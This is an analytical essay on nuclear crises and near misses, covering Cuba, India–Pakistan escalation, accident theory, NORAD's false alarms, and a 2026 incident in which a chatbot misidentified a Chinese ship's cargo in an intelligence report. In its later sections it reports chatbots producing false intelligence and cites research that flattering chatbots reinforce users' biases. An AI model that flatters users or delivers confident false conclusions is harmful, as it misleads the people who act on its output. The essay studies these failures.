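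Bell and Macdonald classify the Cuban missile crisis as brinkmanship because neither leader expected to gain from striking first, and both had poor control over their forces and slow communications. Their example of a firestorm crisis is a hypothetical one between North Korea and the United States. North Korea might use its small arsenal early for fear of losing it, and the United States might attack early to destroy it. The two governments also have few reliable ways to talk. They exchanged threats in 2017 but did not fight, so that episode did not test how a war between them would develop.

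A crisis can also change type as it develops. If American troops had landed in Cuba, Soviet commanders facing defeat would have had a strong incentive to use their tactical weapons, and the brinkmanship crisis would have become a firestorm. Cuba is therefore classed as a brinkmanship crisis partly because Kennedy decided not to invade.

Each type of crisis tests different barriers. Cuba tested whether governments could survive incidents they had not ordered, and Kargil tested whether a deliberate limit would hold. Doklam tested neither very severely. By the 95 per cent standard used for the survival record, twenty independent crises without nuclear use would rule out an average risk above about 14 per cent per crisis. A single survived crisis rules out only a risk above 95 per cent, and if a type has no cases, the record sets no upper limit on its risk. Bell and Macdonald expect leaders to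 enter a firestorm crisis only over absolutely vital interests, so the record will probably always contain more of the safer types.

### What the Cuban crisis left behind

Official messages between Washington and Moscow took about six hours during the Cuban missile crisis, and the Americans needed twelve to receive and decode Khrushchev's letter of 26 October. In 1963 the two governments set up a direct link, the hotline. McNamara recalled that they first used it during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. In one message, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, warned President Johnson that if he wanted war he would get war. A faster channel can help leaders correct a mistake, but they can also use it to threaten each other.

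In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of an accident or unexplained incident that might cause a nuclear detonation. They also promised notice if their warning systems detected unidentified objects in circumstances that could create a risk of war. The agreement addressed a danger that good judgement by the leaders could not have removed. It did not settle every misunderstanding, as Brezhnev's protest over the NORAD alarm of November 1979 showed.

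Leaders may also have become more cautious. According to the New York Review of Books, how the crisis ended prepared the way for the test-ban treaty of 1963, and Toton and Scouras say that avoiding direct confrontation helped keep the rest of the Cold War stable. Bell and Nicholas Miller are more sceptical in a chapter of *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan, 2022). They test the theory of nuclear learning, which holds that states with nuclear weapons discover over time that the weapons are useful only for deterrence, that they need firm safeguards against accidents, and that accepting mutual vulnerability is better than an arms race.

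They find the best evidence for this in the handling of accidents. The hotline, agreements on accidents and electronic locks on weapons were improvements, and the United States had 19 nuclear weapon accidents in the 1950s, 12 in the 1960s and only one from 1970 to 1980. But neither superpower stopped seeking nuclear superiority. President Nixon considered using nuclear weapons in Vietnam and put nuclear forces on alert to send signals in 1969 and 1973. Bell and Miller also point out that crises may have become rarer after the early 1960s because the two sides had settled the political disputes behind them. A decade with few crises is therefore weak evidence that leaders had learned to be careful.

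Keeping the bargain over Turkey secret made it harder to learn the right lesson from the crisis. According to the Washington Monthly, Kennedy hid his own commitment and leaked his displeasure with Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the United Nations, for suggesting a similar one. The resulting magazine article portrayed Kennedy as tough and Stevenson as weak. Anyone who studied that version would have concluded that firmness won, because they would not have known about the concession.

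Kennedy's advisers expected others to study the Cuban missile crisis. Commentary's *The Missiles of October Twenty Years Later* (1982) quotes McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, on its "extraordinary pedagogical importance". The CWIHP Bulletin, from a research project on Cold War archives, calls the crisis the most cited and most misused historical analogy in later American policy. Its examples range from the gradual escalation in Vietnam to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Hardliners in Hanoi concluded from the crisis that the Soviet Union was weak, and they stepped up the war in South Vietnam.

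It is hard to say how much such lessons affected later decisions. McNamara said the main reason for American policy in Vietnam was fear that communism would spread across South-East Asia. That fear predated the missile crisis. Confidence from Cuba may have had more influence on how American leaders escalated the war than on whether they entered it.

### India and Pakistan: caution or confidence?

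India and Pakistan offer a better test, because they have been through several crises since both openly tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Later crises should have escalated less than earlier ones if surviving those mainly made leaders cautious, and more if it convinced them that they could control the risk.

| Crisis | India's furthest military step |
|---|---|
| 1999, Kargil | Air and ground attacks on its own side of the Line of Control |
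| 2001–02, after an attack on parliament | Large mobilisation without an attack |
| 2008, after the Mumbai attacks | No military retaliation |
| 2016, after an attack on troops in Kashmir | Ground raid across the Line of Control |
| 2019, Balakot | Air strike on undisputed Pakistani territory |
| May 2025 | Missile strikes in Pakistan, including on air bases |

The Kargil war began in May 1999 when Pakistani soldiers and guerrillas crossed the Line of Control. India ordered its air force not to cross it, even though widening the war would have eased the pressure on its troops and reduced casualties. India's national security adviser, Brajesh Mishra, later said the leadership was "95 percent sure" it would not need to cross, but that crossing would have risked nuclear use. By early July Pakistan was close to defeat. President Clinton told Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, to withdraw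 unconditionally, and Sharif agreed.

Outside pressure and India's military success both helped end the war, and the evidence does not show which mattered more. According to Bell and Miller, Indian officials concluded that they could fight and win a limited war despite Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan lost but continued to treat its arsenal as a shield that allowed it to challenge India. Sharif's government held no official inquiry, largely because it feared opposition from the army. An honest review was also difficult because Pakistan wanted to maintain the fiction that insurgents had started the fighting.

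India held back in the two crises after Kargil, but many Indian officials did not consider the results a success. In 2002 Pakistan made mostly cosmetic concessions on terrorism, and in 2008 the possibility of nuclear use deterred India from retaliating for the Mumbai attacks. India developed plans for faster conventional attacks and, according to research that Bell and Miller cite, became more interested in being able to destroy Pakistan's long-range nuclear weapons before Pakistan could use them. That ability could strengthen India's position, but it would also give Pakistan a stronger reason to use those weapons early.

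In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed Indian police in Kashmir, and India bombed what it called a militant camp near Balakot. No nuclear-armed state had bombed the undisputed territory of another before. India also alerted its nuclear forces and considered missile strikes. Pakistan retaliated from the air and captured an Indian pilot. Narang and Sagan think the crisis could have become much worse if the pilot had died, Pakistan had accidentally hit civilians or India had fired its missiles. Mike Pompeo, then the American secretary of state, wrote in his memoir that he and his staff spent a night persuading each side that the other was not preparing for nuclear war, though he had a reason to emphasise his own role. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, gave voters a simpler account, saying the air strike had shown that Pakistan's nuclear threats were a bluff.

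India went further in May 2025. After gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May Indian missiles hit targets in Pakistan's Punjab province as well as in Pakistani-administered Kashmir. Over the next three days both sides used drones and missiles, and India struck several air bases, including one in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters that oversees Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian aircraft, and India later acknowledged some losses. President Trump announced a ceasefire on 10 May and claimed credit for mediation. Pakistan thanked him, but India insisted that the two countries' military officers had agreed it directly. Both governments claimed victory. Modi said India would no longer give in to nuclear blackmail, and Pakistan promoted its army chief to field marshal.

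The India-Pakistan crises from 2008 to 2025 fit growing confidence better than growing caution. They do not prove that surviving earlier crises caused the change, because India also acquired better weapons and faced public anger after each attack. Leaders still showed restraint once fighting had begun, stopping within days in both 2019 and 2025 without using nuclear weapons.

India has some reason for confidence after a limited strike, since Pakistan did not respond to that step with nuclear weapons. But the strike is much weaker evidence about the next step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Pakistan would use a nuclear weapon at one of ten levels of escalation and that India considers each equally likely. The risk at the first level is 1 in 10. If India passes five levels safely, repeating them is safe as long as Pakistan's threshold has not moved, but the risk at the sixth is 1 in 5,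 because only five possible thresholds remain.

The fighting at Kargil was relatively easy to control partly because it stayed in one area, far from either side's nuclear forces and command centres. India's strike on Rawalpindi weakened that protection, because a Pakistani officer who saw missiles landing near nuclear headquarters would have had to decide whether India was attacking an air base or trying to disable the arsenal.

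## Whether organisations learn from near misses

Indian and Pakistani leaders drew lessons mainly about each other. After a near miss, the armed forces that operate nuclear weapons have the more practical task of finding out what failed and fixing it before it fails again. Organisation theorists disagree about how well anyone can do this with dangerous and complicated technology.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

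The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them, because they are both complexly interactive and tightly coupled. A system is complexly interactive if its parts can affect one another in ways that neither designers nor operators expected. It is tightly coupled if each step follows the last so quickly that people have little time to stop and think. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most of the ways it might fail. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so its staff have time to sort out problems. In a system with both properties, small failures can combine unexpectedly and spread before operators understand them, and the operators or safety equipment may make things worse in the meantime. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from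 the system's design, not because they are frequent.

Two nuclear forces that watch each other can behave like a single system of this kind. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, describes how this might happen. One side receives a false alarm and raises its readiness while officers check the warning. The other side detects the higher readiness and reacts, and its reaction seems to confirm the alarm.

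Safeguards can add to the trouble because they can fail too. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a sensor reports a false attack on 1 per cent of days and would miss 1 per cent of real attacks. An air force adds a second, independent sensor of the same quality. If it reacts when either sensor reports an attack, it will miss only one real attack in 10,000, but it will have false alarms on about 2 per cent of days. If it waits until both sensors agree, false alarms fall to one day in 10,000, but missed attacks rise to about 2 per cent. The second sensor therefore makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common, and a force that fears a surprise attack will want to react to either sensor.

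Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, among them Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, were more hopeful. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do hazardous work every day with very few serious accidents. Their work, which became known as high reliability theory, holds that an organisation can keep failure rare if its leaders put safety first, duplicate critical parts and checks, train people constantly, and let those nearest a problem act on it. The organisation must also encourage staff to report small errors and learn from them.

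The two schools are closer than their names suggest. Perrow accepted that air traffic control had become safer, but he credited better organisation and technical changes that made the system less complex and less tightly coupled. The two schools disagree mostly about whether care and training are enough when the system's structure stays the same.

### Sagan's test on American nuclear forces

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz over the spread of nuclear weapons, tested both theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). American nuclear forces were a hard case for Perrow's theory because they had money, discipline, constant training and every reason to avoid an accidental war. Sagan studied the records of the Cuban missile crisis, the bomber crash at Thule and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980. He found more dangerous incidents than officials had acknowledged, including several that had started in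 the safeguards.

In October 1962, for example, a guard at Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so pilots heard the signal to take off and went to their nuclear-armed interceptors. An officer drove onto the runway, flashing his lights, to stop them.

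The B-52 that crashed near Thule in January 1968 was serving as a safeguard. Its crew was watching the early-warning radar there so that, if the base went silent, they could tell Strategic Air Command (SAC) whether the Soviet Union had attacked it or its communications had merely failed. But if one of the bomber's weapons had detonated near the base, the radar and the aircraft would both have gone silent, as SAC would have expected in an attack.

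Some faults also recurred. On 28 October 1962, operators at a radar in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported a missile heading for Florida. They were running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they mistook the combination for an attack. In 1979, a test scenario got into NORAD's live display. Sagan thought that secrecy, loyalty to the unit and a habit of blaming operators had made it harder to learn from such events. He concluded that the evidence supported Perrow's theory better than its rival.

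Still, the forces Sagan studied never started an accidental war, which fits high reliability theory. But a few decades without one do little to rule out normal accident theory.

A better objection is that high reliability theorists expect organisations to make errors and catch them, and someone caught every error that Sagan describes. His incidents therefore fit both theories to some extent. The strongest evidence for Perrow is a smaller set of incidents, those in which safeguards caused trouble and the two in which test data looked like an attack. Even here, Sagan could not compare the incidents that safeguards caused with those they prevented, because nobody records an accident that a backup part prevented.

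### Supporters and opponents after the same false alarm

An organisation can learn from a near miss only if its members at least partly agree on what it means. Plous (1991), in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, examined how people with fixed views of a technology react when it breaks down without causing a disaster. In his study of nuclear deterrence, he divided participants by whether they thought it made the United States safer or less safe. All of them read the same article about a real incident in which officials took three minutes to recognise that an alert was false. Afterwards, both groups held their original view more strongly. Supporters tended to comment on the safeguards that had worked, while opponents tended to comment on the breakdown.

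The length of the alert given in such an article could itself affect readers. Borning (1987) gives a similarly short version of the 3 June 1980 alarm, in which officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds. In official accounts, SAC stood down 33 minutes after the first reading. Someone who knew only the short version would think better of the safeguards.

Plous concluded that people interpret evidence with a bias that protects their existing beliefs. Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, argue that unbiased people could produce the same result. A caught false alarm is good or bad news depending on whether safety relies more on a faultless warning system or on good safeguards behind it. People who had heard of earlier false alarms would already have based their view of deterrence partly on their answer to that question, so another such alarm would push them further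 in the same direction.

In a simple example, an officer and a campaigner both start out thinking the nuclear system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The officer is 80 per cent sure that safeguards matter more than the warning system, and the campaigner is 80 per cent sure of the opposite. They agree that a caught false alarm is twice as likely in a safe system as in an unsafe one if safeguards matter more, and half as likely if the warning system does. After one caught alarm, Bayes' rule raises the officer's belief that the system is safe from 50 to 60 per cent and lowers the campaigner's to 40. After a second, they are at 68 and 32 per cent. A psychologist who first met them between the two alarms would see a supporter and an opponent move further apart on the same evidence, although neither had made a mistake.

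Two details of the experiment fit this account. Most participants had already heard of the incident, and when Plous asked them whether the breakdown or the working safeguards mattered more, their answers matched the direction in which they changed their minds. But a supporter who decided that safeguards matter more because it suits his view would give the same answer, so the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

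Later research is mixed on how common the effect is. According to Benoît and Dubra, several experiments on other topics found that people grew further apart in their own reports of how much their beliefs had changed, but not in ratings taken before and after. Some of the effect may therefore lie in how people describe their change of mind.

If Benoît and Dubra are right, more stories of false alarms will do little to settle the argument between people like the officer and the campaigner. They recommend giving people evidence on the side question instead. For a warning system, that evidence would show how often each barrier fails and whether the barriers fail together.

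### Feeling safer after a lucky escape

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley, who study management at Georgetown University, looked for a different error, one that does not require people to disagree beforehand. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), they asked participants to rate a project manager whose mission had ended in success, failure or a near miss. According to their 2011 Harvard Business Review article with Peter Madsen, the manager had launched an unmanned spacecraft without investigating a possible design flaw. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused a problem and only the position of the sun saved the mission. Business students, NASA employees and contractors judged the manager as favourably in that version as when nothing had gone wrong.

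In another experiment, students operated a simulated Mars rover day by day, with payoffs that depended on their decisions. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone data on wheel damage, and one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. The students had to decide whether to drive on into a likely storm that carried a 40 per cent chance of catastrophic wheel failure. According to the 2011 article, three-quarters of those who knew that the rover had come through earlier storms drove on, compared with 13 per cent of the others. Both groups knew that the risk was 40 per cent, so the near misses had changed how people felt about that risk.

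Feeling safer after such a history can be reasonable. If the 40 per cent had been a rough guess, each storm that did no damage would have been a reason to lower it, but only slightly, because a rover with a 40 per cent chance of failure in each storm still survives three in a row about 22 per cent of the time.

Expertise in risk seems to do little to stop people feeling safer after a near miss. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) describes a study in which members of the public and experts on risk analysis and natural disasters chose how much insurance to buy. In both groups, people who had experienced a near miss bought less than people who had not, and some bought none. People who had escaped an earlier disaster by chance were also less willing to leave before a hurricane. The inclusion of experts makes the result more relevant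 to military staff, but choosing insurance at leisure is very different from assessing a missile warning in a few minutes. Warning officers also practise with false data all the time, which might make a single good outcome affect their judgment either less or more.

The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimated later dangers and took more risks. This tendency was weaker when people saw it as a disaster that almost happened, and they were more willing to take precautions. Writing for PreventionWeb, the researchers call the first kind a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one. They add that many events can be seen either way, such as when a chance arrangement of trees saves a house from a mudslide.

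Their definition of a near miss covers only events that chance kept from becoming disasters, so they can call feeling safe afterwards an error. It excludes cases such as the NORAD alarm of November 1979, which officers ended by checking the sensors.

A more alarming description of a near miss does not always lead to safer behaviour. A general who becomes more worried about a surprise attack may put his missiles on higher alert, which leaves less time to discover a false alarm. Homeowners who buy insurance because they are worried about hurricanes do not make a hurricane more likely.

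### Repairs after the alarms of 1979 and 1980

After NORAD's false alarm in November 1979, Harold Brown, the defence secretary, reassured President Carter that the checks had worked. After three more incidents in May and June 1980, he told Carter that he considered the situation "very serious", according to the National Security Archive. The checks had worked in June too, but the repeated fault gave him a new reason to doubt that anyone had repaired the system.

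To find the fault, NORAD put all its computers into the configuration of 3 June and installed a software trap, which resulted in another false alarm on 6 June. Its talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, lists what the three events had in common, including the computers' configuration and the sudden display of large numbers of missiles. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics*, which discusses the particle collider at CERN, likewise recommends combining records of several faults, because a single alarm may not reveal that the system behaves differently from how its operators assume.

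By the time of the talking paper, NORAD was sending its warnings through a backup computer, which would stay in use until engineers had verified a repair to the main one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had redefined the warning conferences. Under a new rule, SAC would not prepare its forces until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in its system, or until data came directly from the sensors.

This rule would have kept the bomber crews out of their aircraft on 3 June, when NORAD had no sign of an attack. It protected SAC from errors in NORAD's messages but not in its judgement, so it would have been less useful in a case like the radar alarm of October 1979, when NORAD kept repeating that it had high confidence in a track that turned out to be debris.

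NORAD later made more lasting changes. It added error checks to its messages so that a receiving computer could detect digits that had changed on the way. It also built a separate test facility so that staff no longer had to run simulated attacks on the live machine. Staff had requested a similar facility before November 1979, but the funding came only after an embarrassing public false alarm.

It is difficult to say whether serious alarms became rarer. In figures NORAD released for 1977 to 1984, the number of conferences on possible threats rose from 78 in 1979 to 149 in 1980 and 255 in 1983, then fell to 153 in 1984. But these conferences also dealt with real objects, including Soviet test launches, so the rise does not show that the computers were getting worse.

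Equipment faults are a better measure of the repairs. Two separate faults led to Threat Assessment Conferences in the eighteen months to June 1980, and no comparable fault at NORAD became public in the next five years. This record is consistent with successful repairs, but also with faults returning to their normal rate. If faults had continued at the rate of those eighteen months, the chance of a five-year gap would have been only about one in 800. However, people noticed that rate because those months were unusually bad. If the normal rate was one such fault every three years, the chance of a five-year gap was about 19 per cent even without any repairs.

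Experience with a particular system probably helps. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) reports that false alarms have been more common early in a warning system's life, and cites this as one reason to worry about China's plans to build one. A country therefore loses some of what it has learned each time it replaces its equipment.

### When a near miss makes a system safer

Bennett cites airline safety and anaesthesia as fields where professional associations, regulators and companies have greatly reduced bad outcomes by studying incidents. Both fields have enough incidents to compare, and hardly anyone working in them wants to cause harm. Nuclear forces have few incidents and strong reasons to hide them. Their near misses can still lead to improvements if several conditions are met.

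An organisation can learn from a near miss only if somebody reports it, which is least likely when the person on duty deals with it quickly. *Quantifying Interface Procedure Coupling Risks in Digital Nuclear Control Rooms* (2026) covers every reportable event of the relevant kind at the participating nuclear power plants from 2021 to 2025, but warns that the formal reports may still miss brief confusions and near misses that operators resolved themselves. Similarly, nobody logged faults inside NORAD's computers before June 1980.

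Whether people report near misses also depends on what happens to them when they do. Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Resilience vs. vulnerability*, studied psychological safety, the shared belief that colleagues can admit problems without suffering for it, among radiation oncology staff. Psychological safety made more difference to reporting when a near miss had come closer to harming someone. Staff therefore seem most likely to keep quiet about the events their organisation could learn the most from. To address this problem, American aviation has pilots send their reports to NASA instead of to the regulator that can punish them. NASA removes the names, and the regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations.

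Nuclear forces have to punish people who deliberately break the rules for handling weapons, but they could still protect someone who promptly reports an honest mistake. Stanislav Petrov later said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the 1983 false alarm. The Soviet Union still seems to have followed up on the alarm, but it did not need Petrov to report it because its computer had already done so. Fear of punishment does more damage when only the person responsible knows about a dropped tool or a skipped check.

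Leaders also influence which events people notice. ScienceBlog's *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* reports that, in a study of NASA by Peter Madsen and his co-authors, staff recognised more near misses when leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency and when a project seemed important. Without such attention, a warning sign can come to look normal. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. As Literary Hub's *How We Prepare for the Worst Case Scenario or Fail To* summarises it, a departure from the rules becomes the norm when people repeat it without a catastrophe. Engineers had seen damage to the O-ring seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights that landed safely.

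Investigators then have to find the cause, and they are often tempted to stop at human error. When people imagine how an accident could have been avoided, they tend to change something a person did, and then choose remedies aimed at staff instead of equipment. The Pentagon's "wrong tape" story about November 1979 encouraged that kind of remedy. A cause can also remain partly uncertain after an honest search, as it did when NORAD could not make the suspected circuit fail again. It is then safer to add a check that would catch the error whatever caused it, as the new message format did.

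Sometimes an organisation changes nothing until people outside it have seen the damage. SAC kept flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert after the Goldsboro accident in 1961. According to *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, it stopped the day after the crash at Thule, which spread plutonium over the surrounding area. SAC then kept armed bombers ready on runways until 1991. Ending the patrols removed the risk of a crash during one, but the pressure to take off within minutes of a warning remained.

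Outsiders also need to check a repair, because the organisation that made it has an interest in declaring it a success. Senators Hart and Goldwater questioned NORAD's staff and published their findings in October 1980, and Congress's auditors examined the warning computers in 1981. Both inquiries could examine budgets and senior officers as well as the duty crew. No independent body published a comparable review of the Soviet warning system after 1983, so outsiders had to use the orbits of new satellites to infer what Soviet engineers had changed.

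## How near misses involving military AI are recorded and read

Outsiders could judge NORAD's repairs because two senators published what had gone wrong. By contrast, the public has only a news story about the best-known near miss involving a chatbot. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN on 18 September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship that spring because of a chatbot's mistake.

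### The Chinese ship

The ship was in the Middle East during the American war with Iran. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst used AI again to turn its answer into a standard intelligence report, then sent the report out. The military planned to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the report more closely. They found that AI had helped produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and the military called off the operation.

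CNN's account relies on unnamed sources. Four described the plan to intercept the ship. Two said a boarding party was getting ready, and two said aircraft were in the air, with one source saying both. The two most quoted phrases, that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", come from a single source. That person may have known exactly how the report went wrong, but could only guess how Beijing would have reacted to a boarding.

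Lillis and Cohen could not find out what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one. The type of chatbot may matter less than it seems, since a former senior official told them that the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) points out that the ship's destination is also unknown. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* adds that nobody has said which checks the report went through, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had introduced an error.

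Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific replied to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer the news agency AFP, and Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* mentions another request to the Pentagon. Officials appear to have neither confirmed nor denied the story since. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because the operation and the signals intelligence would both be secret. The story is unlikely to be invented, because it has four sources, but it is much less well established than the NORAD alarms.

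Dozens of later articles add no evidence for CNN's account if they all rely on it. Some have made the story more dramatic. TechRadar put "nuclear arms on board" in its headline where CNN reported components, and Engadget writes that the United States nearly attacked the ship, where CNN described preparations to board it. The story of the vote on the submarine B-59 also became more dramatic as it was retold, though historians at least had named witnesses in that case.

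### Close to a boarding, further from a war

The ship incident came very close to a boarding. By the time officials looked again, the plan existed, the aircraft were flying and the boarding party was preparing. The only known remaining barrier was that second look, perhaps along with a commander's final approval.

Rechecking the underlying intelligence mattered more than it would have after a missile warning, because waiting would not have revealed what was in the ship's hold. Without that check, the boarding party would probably have discovered the mistake only when it opened the cargo. But a cargo ship is slow, so commanders probably had hours or days to check, though how urgent the interception seemed would depend on where the ship was going.

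The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a significant diplomatic incident. The crew might have let the Americans search the ship, and Beijing might have done no more than protest furiously. War would probably have followed only if someone had been killed or a Chinese warship had intervened, and both governments had then failed to contain the fighting.

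Even if people agree on the chance of a boarding, they can differ widely on the chance of war, as some made-up figures show. Suppose there was a 50 per cent chance that nobody would look again in time to prevent the boarding, a 5 per cent chance that such a boarding would lead to American and Chinese forces shooting at each other, and a 10 per cent chance that such a clash would become a war. The chance of war was then 0.25 per cent. A pessimist who puts each of the last two chances at 20 per cent gets a 2 per cent chance of war, which is eight times as high. Nothing in CNN's account helps to choose between the two estimates.

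One rough precedent is from 1993, when American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, China protested, and the two countries did not fight. The case shows that intelligence officers can make this kind of mistake without using a chatbot. It is also mildly reassuring that the mistake did not lead to war, but China had agreed to the inspection, whereas in 2026 armed Americans would have boarded a ship during a war.

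Biddle (2026) goes furthest, writing in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that the incident could have led to human extinction, and contrasting it with vaguer fears that AI will escape control. Extinction would have required a boarding, a war, large-scale nuclear use and then effects that killed everyone, so describing the incident this way gives little indication of how close it came to any of these outcomes. His stronger point is that the error nearly led to a confrontation even though people supervised the chatbot and made every decision themselves.

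### A working check or a lucky look

The Maritime Executive calls the episode merely a misuse of resources, because officials caught the error in time. On that reading, a pre-operation review worked as intended. The alarming reading is that a false report got past its author, everyone who received it and the operation's planners, until somebody happened to look again at the last moment.

Which of the two interpretations is right depends on why officials went back to the report, which CNN does not explain. If American forces always re-examine the underlying intelligence before boarding a foreign ship, the check would probably catch the next such error too. If instead an officer got curious about an odd phrase, another officer might have let it pass.

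The fact that officials caught this error is still some evidence that a real check exists. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking that a routine review, which would catch 95 per cent of such errors, is as likely as occasional curiosity, which would catch 20 per cent. After learning that officials caught this one, she should be about 83 per cent confident in the routine review. She should put the chance that the next such error is caught at about 82 per cent, up from 57.5 per cent before. Nearly one in five would still get through, which is a poor rate for a check meant to keep a chatbot's error from leading to an armed boarding.

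The incident also suggests that such errors start often. One of CNN's sources said that chatbots had produced other false results across the intelligence community since the tools began to spread. People usually notice when a boarding was a mistake, but they may never discover a false claim that only moves a surveillance aircraft or adds another doubtful name to a list.

### Trusting the chatbot and trusting the format

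Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, calls the analyst's report a textbook example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and to overlook what it has not flagged. This is plausible but unproven, because the analyst may instead have been too rushed to check the chatbot's output. Some older intelligence officials told Lillis and Cohen that AI has put analysts under pressure to produce reports faster, and several sources thought that younger analysts were more likely to trust the tools uncritically. The two explanations call for different remedies, since training helps with misplaced trust but does not give analysts more time to check.

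Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who do not ask where their data came from. She said AI makes it easier for them to feel confident and harder to see the data's origin.

Research on ordinary users suggests that the problem may go beyond inattention. Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton business school found that people using chatbots spent less and less time checking the results. They relied on the chatbot's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that chatbots that flatter their users give them false confidence and reinforce their existing biases. If the analyst already suspected the ship and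 phrased the question in a way that showed it, a flattering chatbot could have confirmed the suspicion. But nobody has published the analyst's question, and an intelligence officer should be more used to doubting sources than most people.

The commanders made a different mistake, which was to trust a standard report from an American analyst. As far as anyone has reported, they did not know that a chatbot was involved, so they can't have trusted it too much. Trusting such a report was reasonable until recently, because writing one took time and some knowledge of the subject, so a well-made report was modest evidence that somebody had thought about its contents. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds, whether the contents are right or wrong. If the analysis had been labeled as drafted by AI, someone might have looked at the manifest earlier.

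The report may also have seemed better supported than it was. It drew on open sources and signals intelligence, which sound like two independent kinds of evidence in agreement, but one chatbot had processed both and produced a single conclusion. NORAD's officers could check the sensors separately, whereas a reader who saw only the chatbot's conclusion had no separate assessment to compare it with.

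Governments usually respond to concerns about military AI by promising to keep a human in the loop, meaning that a person makes the final decision. Keating cites the 2024 joint statement in which the United States and China agreed that AI should not have the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Such a promise would have made no difference to the ship, because the chatbot had no authority and it was people who chose to believe it, send out the report and prepare to board. One of CNN's sources said the military has no real guidance on how a human in the loop will prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces.

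Human reviewers may also add little protection. According to Keating's summary, the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that Israeli personnel in the early part of the Gaza war often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that picked out suspected members of Hamas, though it was wrong as much as 10 per cent of the time. An officer who approves nearly everything stops few errors, even if the review is formally a safeguard.

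### USS Gettysburg

A better-documented case involves older automation. Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against drones and missiles from the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The cruiser's crew mistook a returning American F/A-18 Super Hornet for a Houthi anti-ship missile and shot it down. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the incident using the Navy's investigation. The two airmen watched the cruiser's missile turn towards them and ejected just before it struck. Rescuers recovered both.

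About a minute later, Gettysburg fired at a second Super Hornet, which had recently taken fuel from the first and was approaching the carrier. The pilot lit the afterburners and kept a hand on the ejection handle. He saw the missile's motor burn out, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths (roughly 20 to 40 metres) behind the jet before falling into the sea.

Gettysburg used Aegis, a highly automated system that tracks aircraft and missiles and helps the crew engage them. Aegis isn't a chatbot, and the captain decided to fire, but the case is comparable to that of the Chinese ship because in both, people acted on a false identification that their equipment had helped produce or failed to correct.

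Many barriers were supposed to protect the jets. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) lets aircraft identify themselves electronically, and the Link 16 data link shares their positions. The ship had its own radar, a radar aircraft was flying overhead, and other people could call for a ceasefire. That night the IFF was faulty and Link 16 had been dropping out for hours. The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft was having trouble with its radar. The ship's crew ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

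Some of these failures arose because Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group and had missed the planning for that day's strike on the Houthis. Its crew had also failed to pass reports of broken equipment up the chain of command, and the people on watch did not know the IFF was down. A jet that does not identify itself looks like an enemy to someone who believes the system works. This is the second form of automation bias, in which people overlook a problem because the machine has not flagged it.

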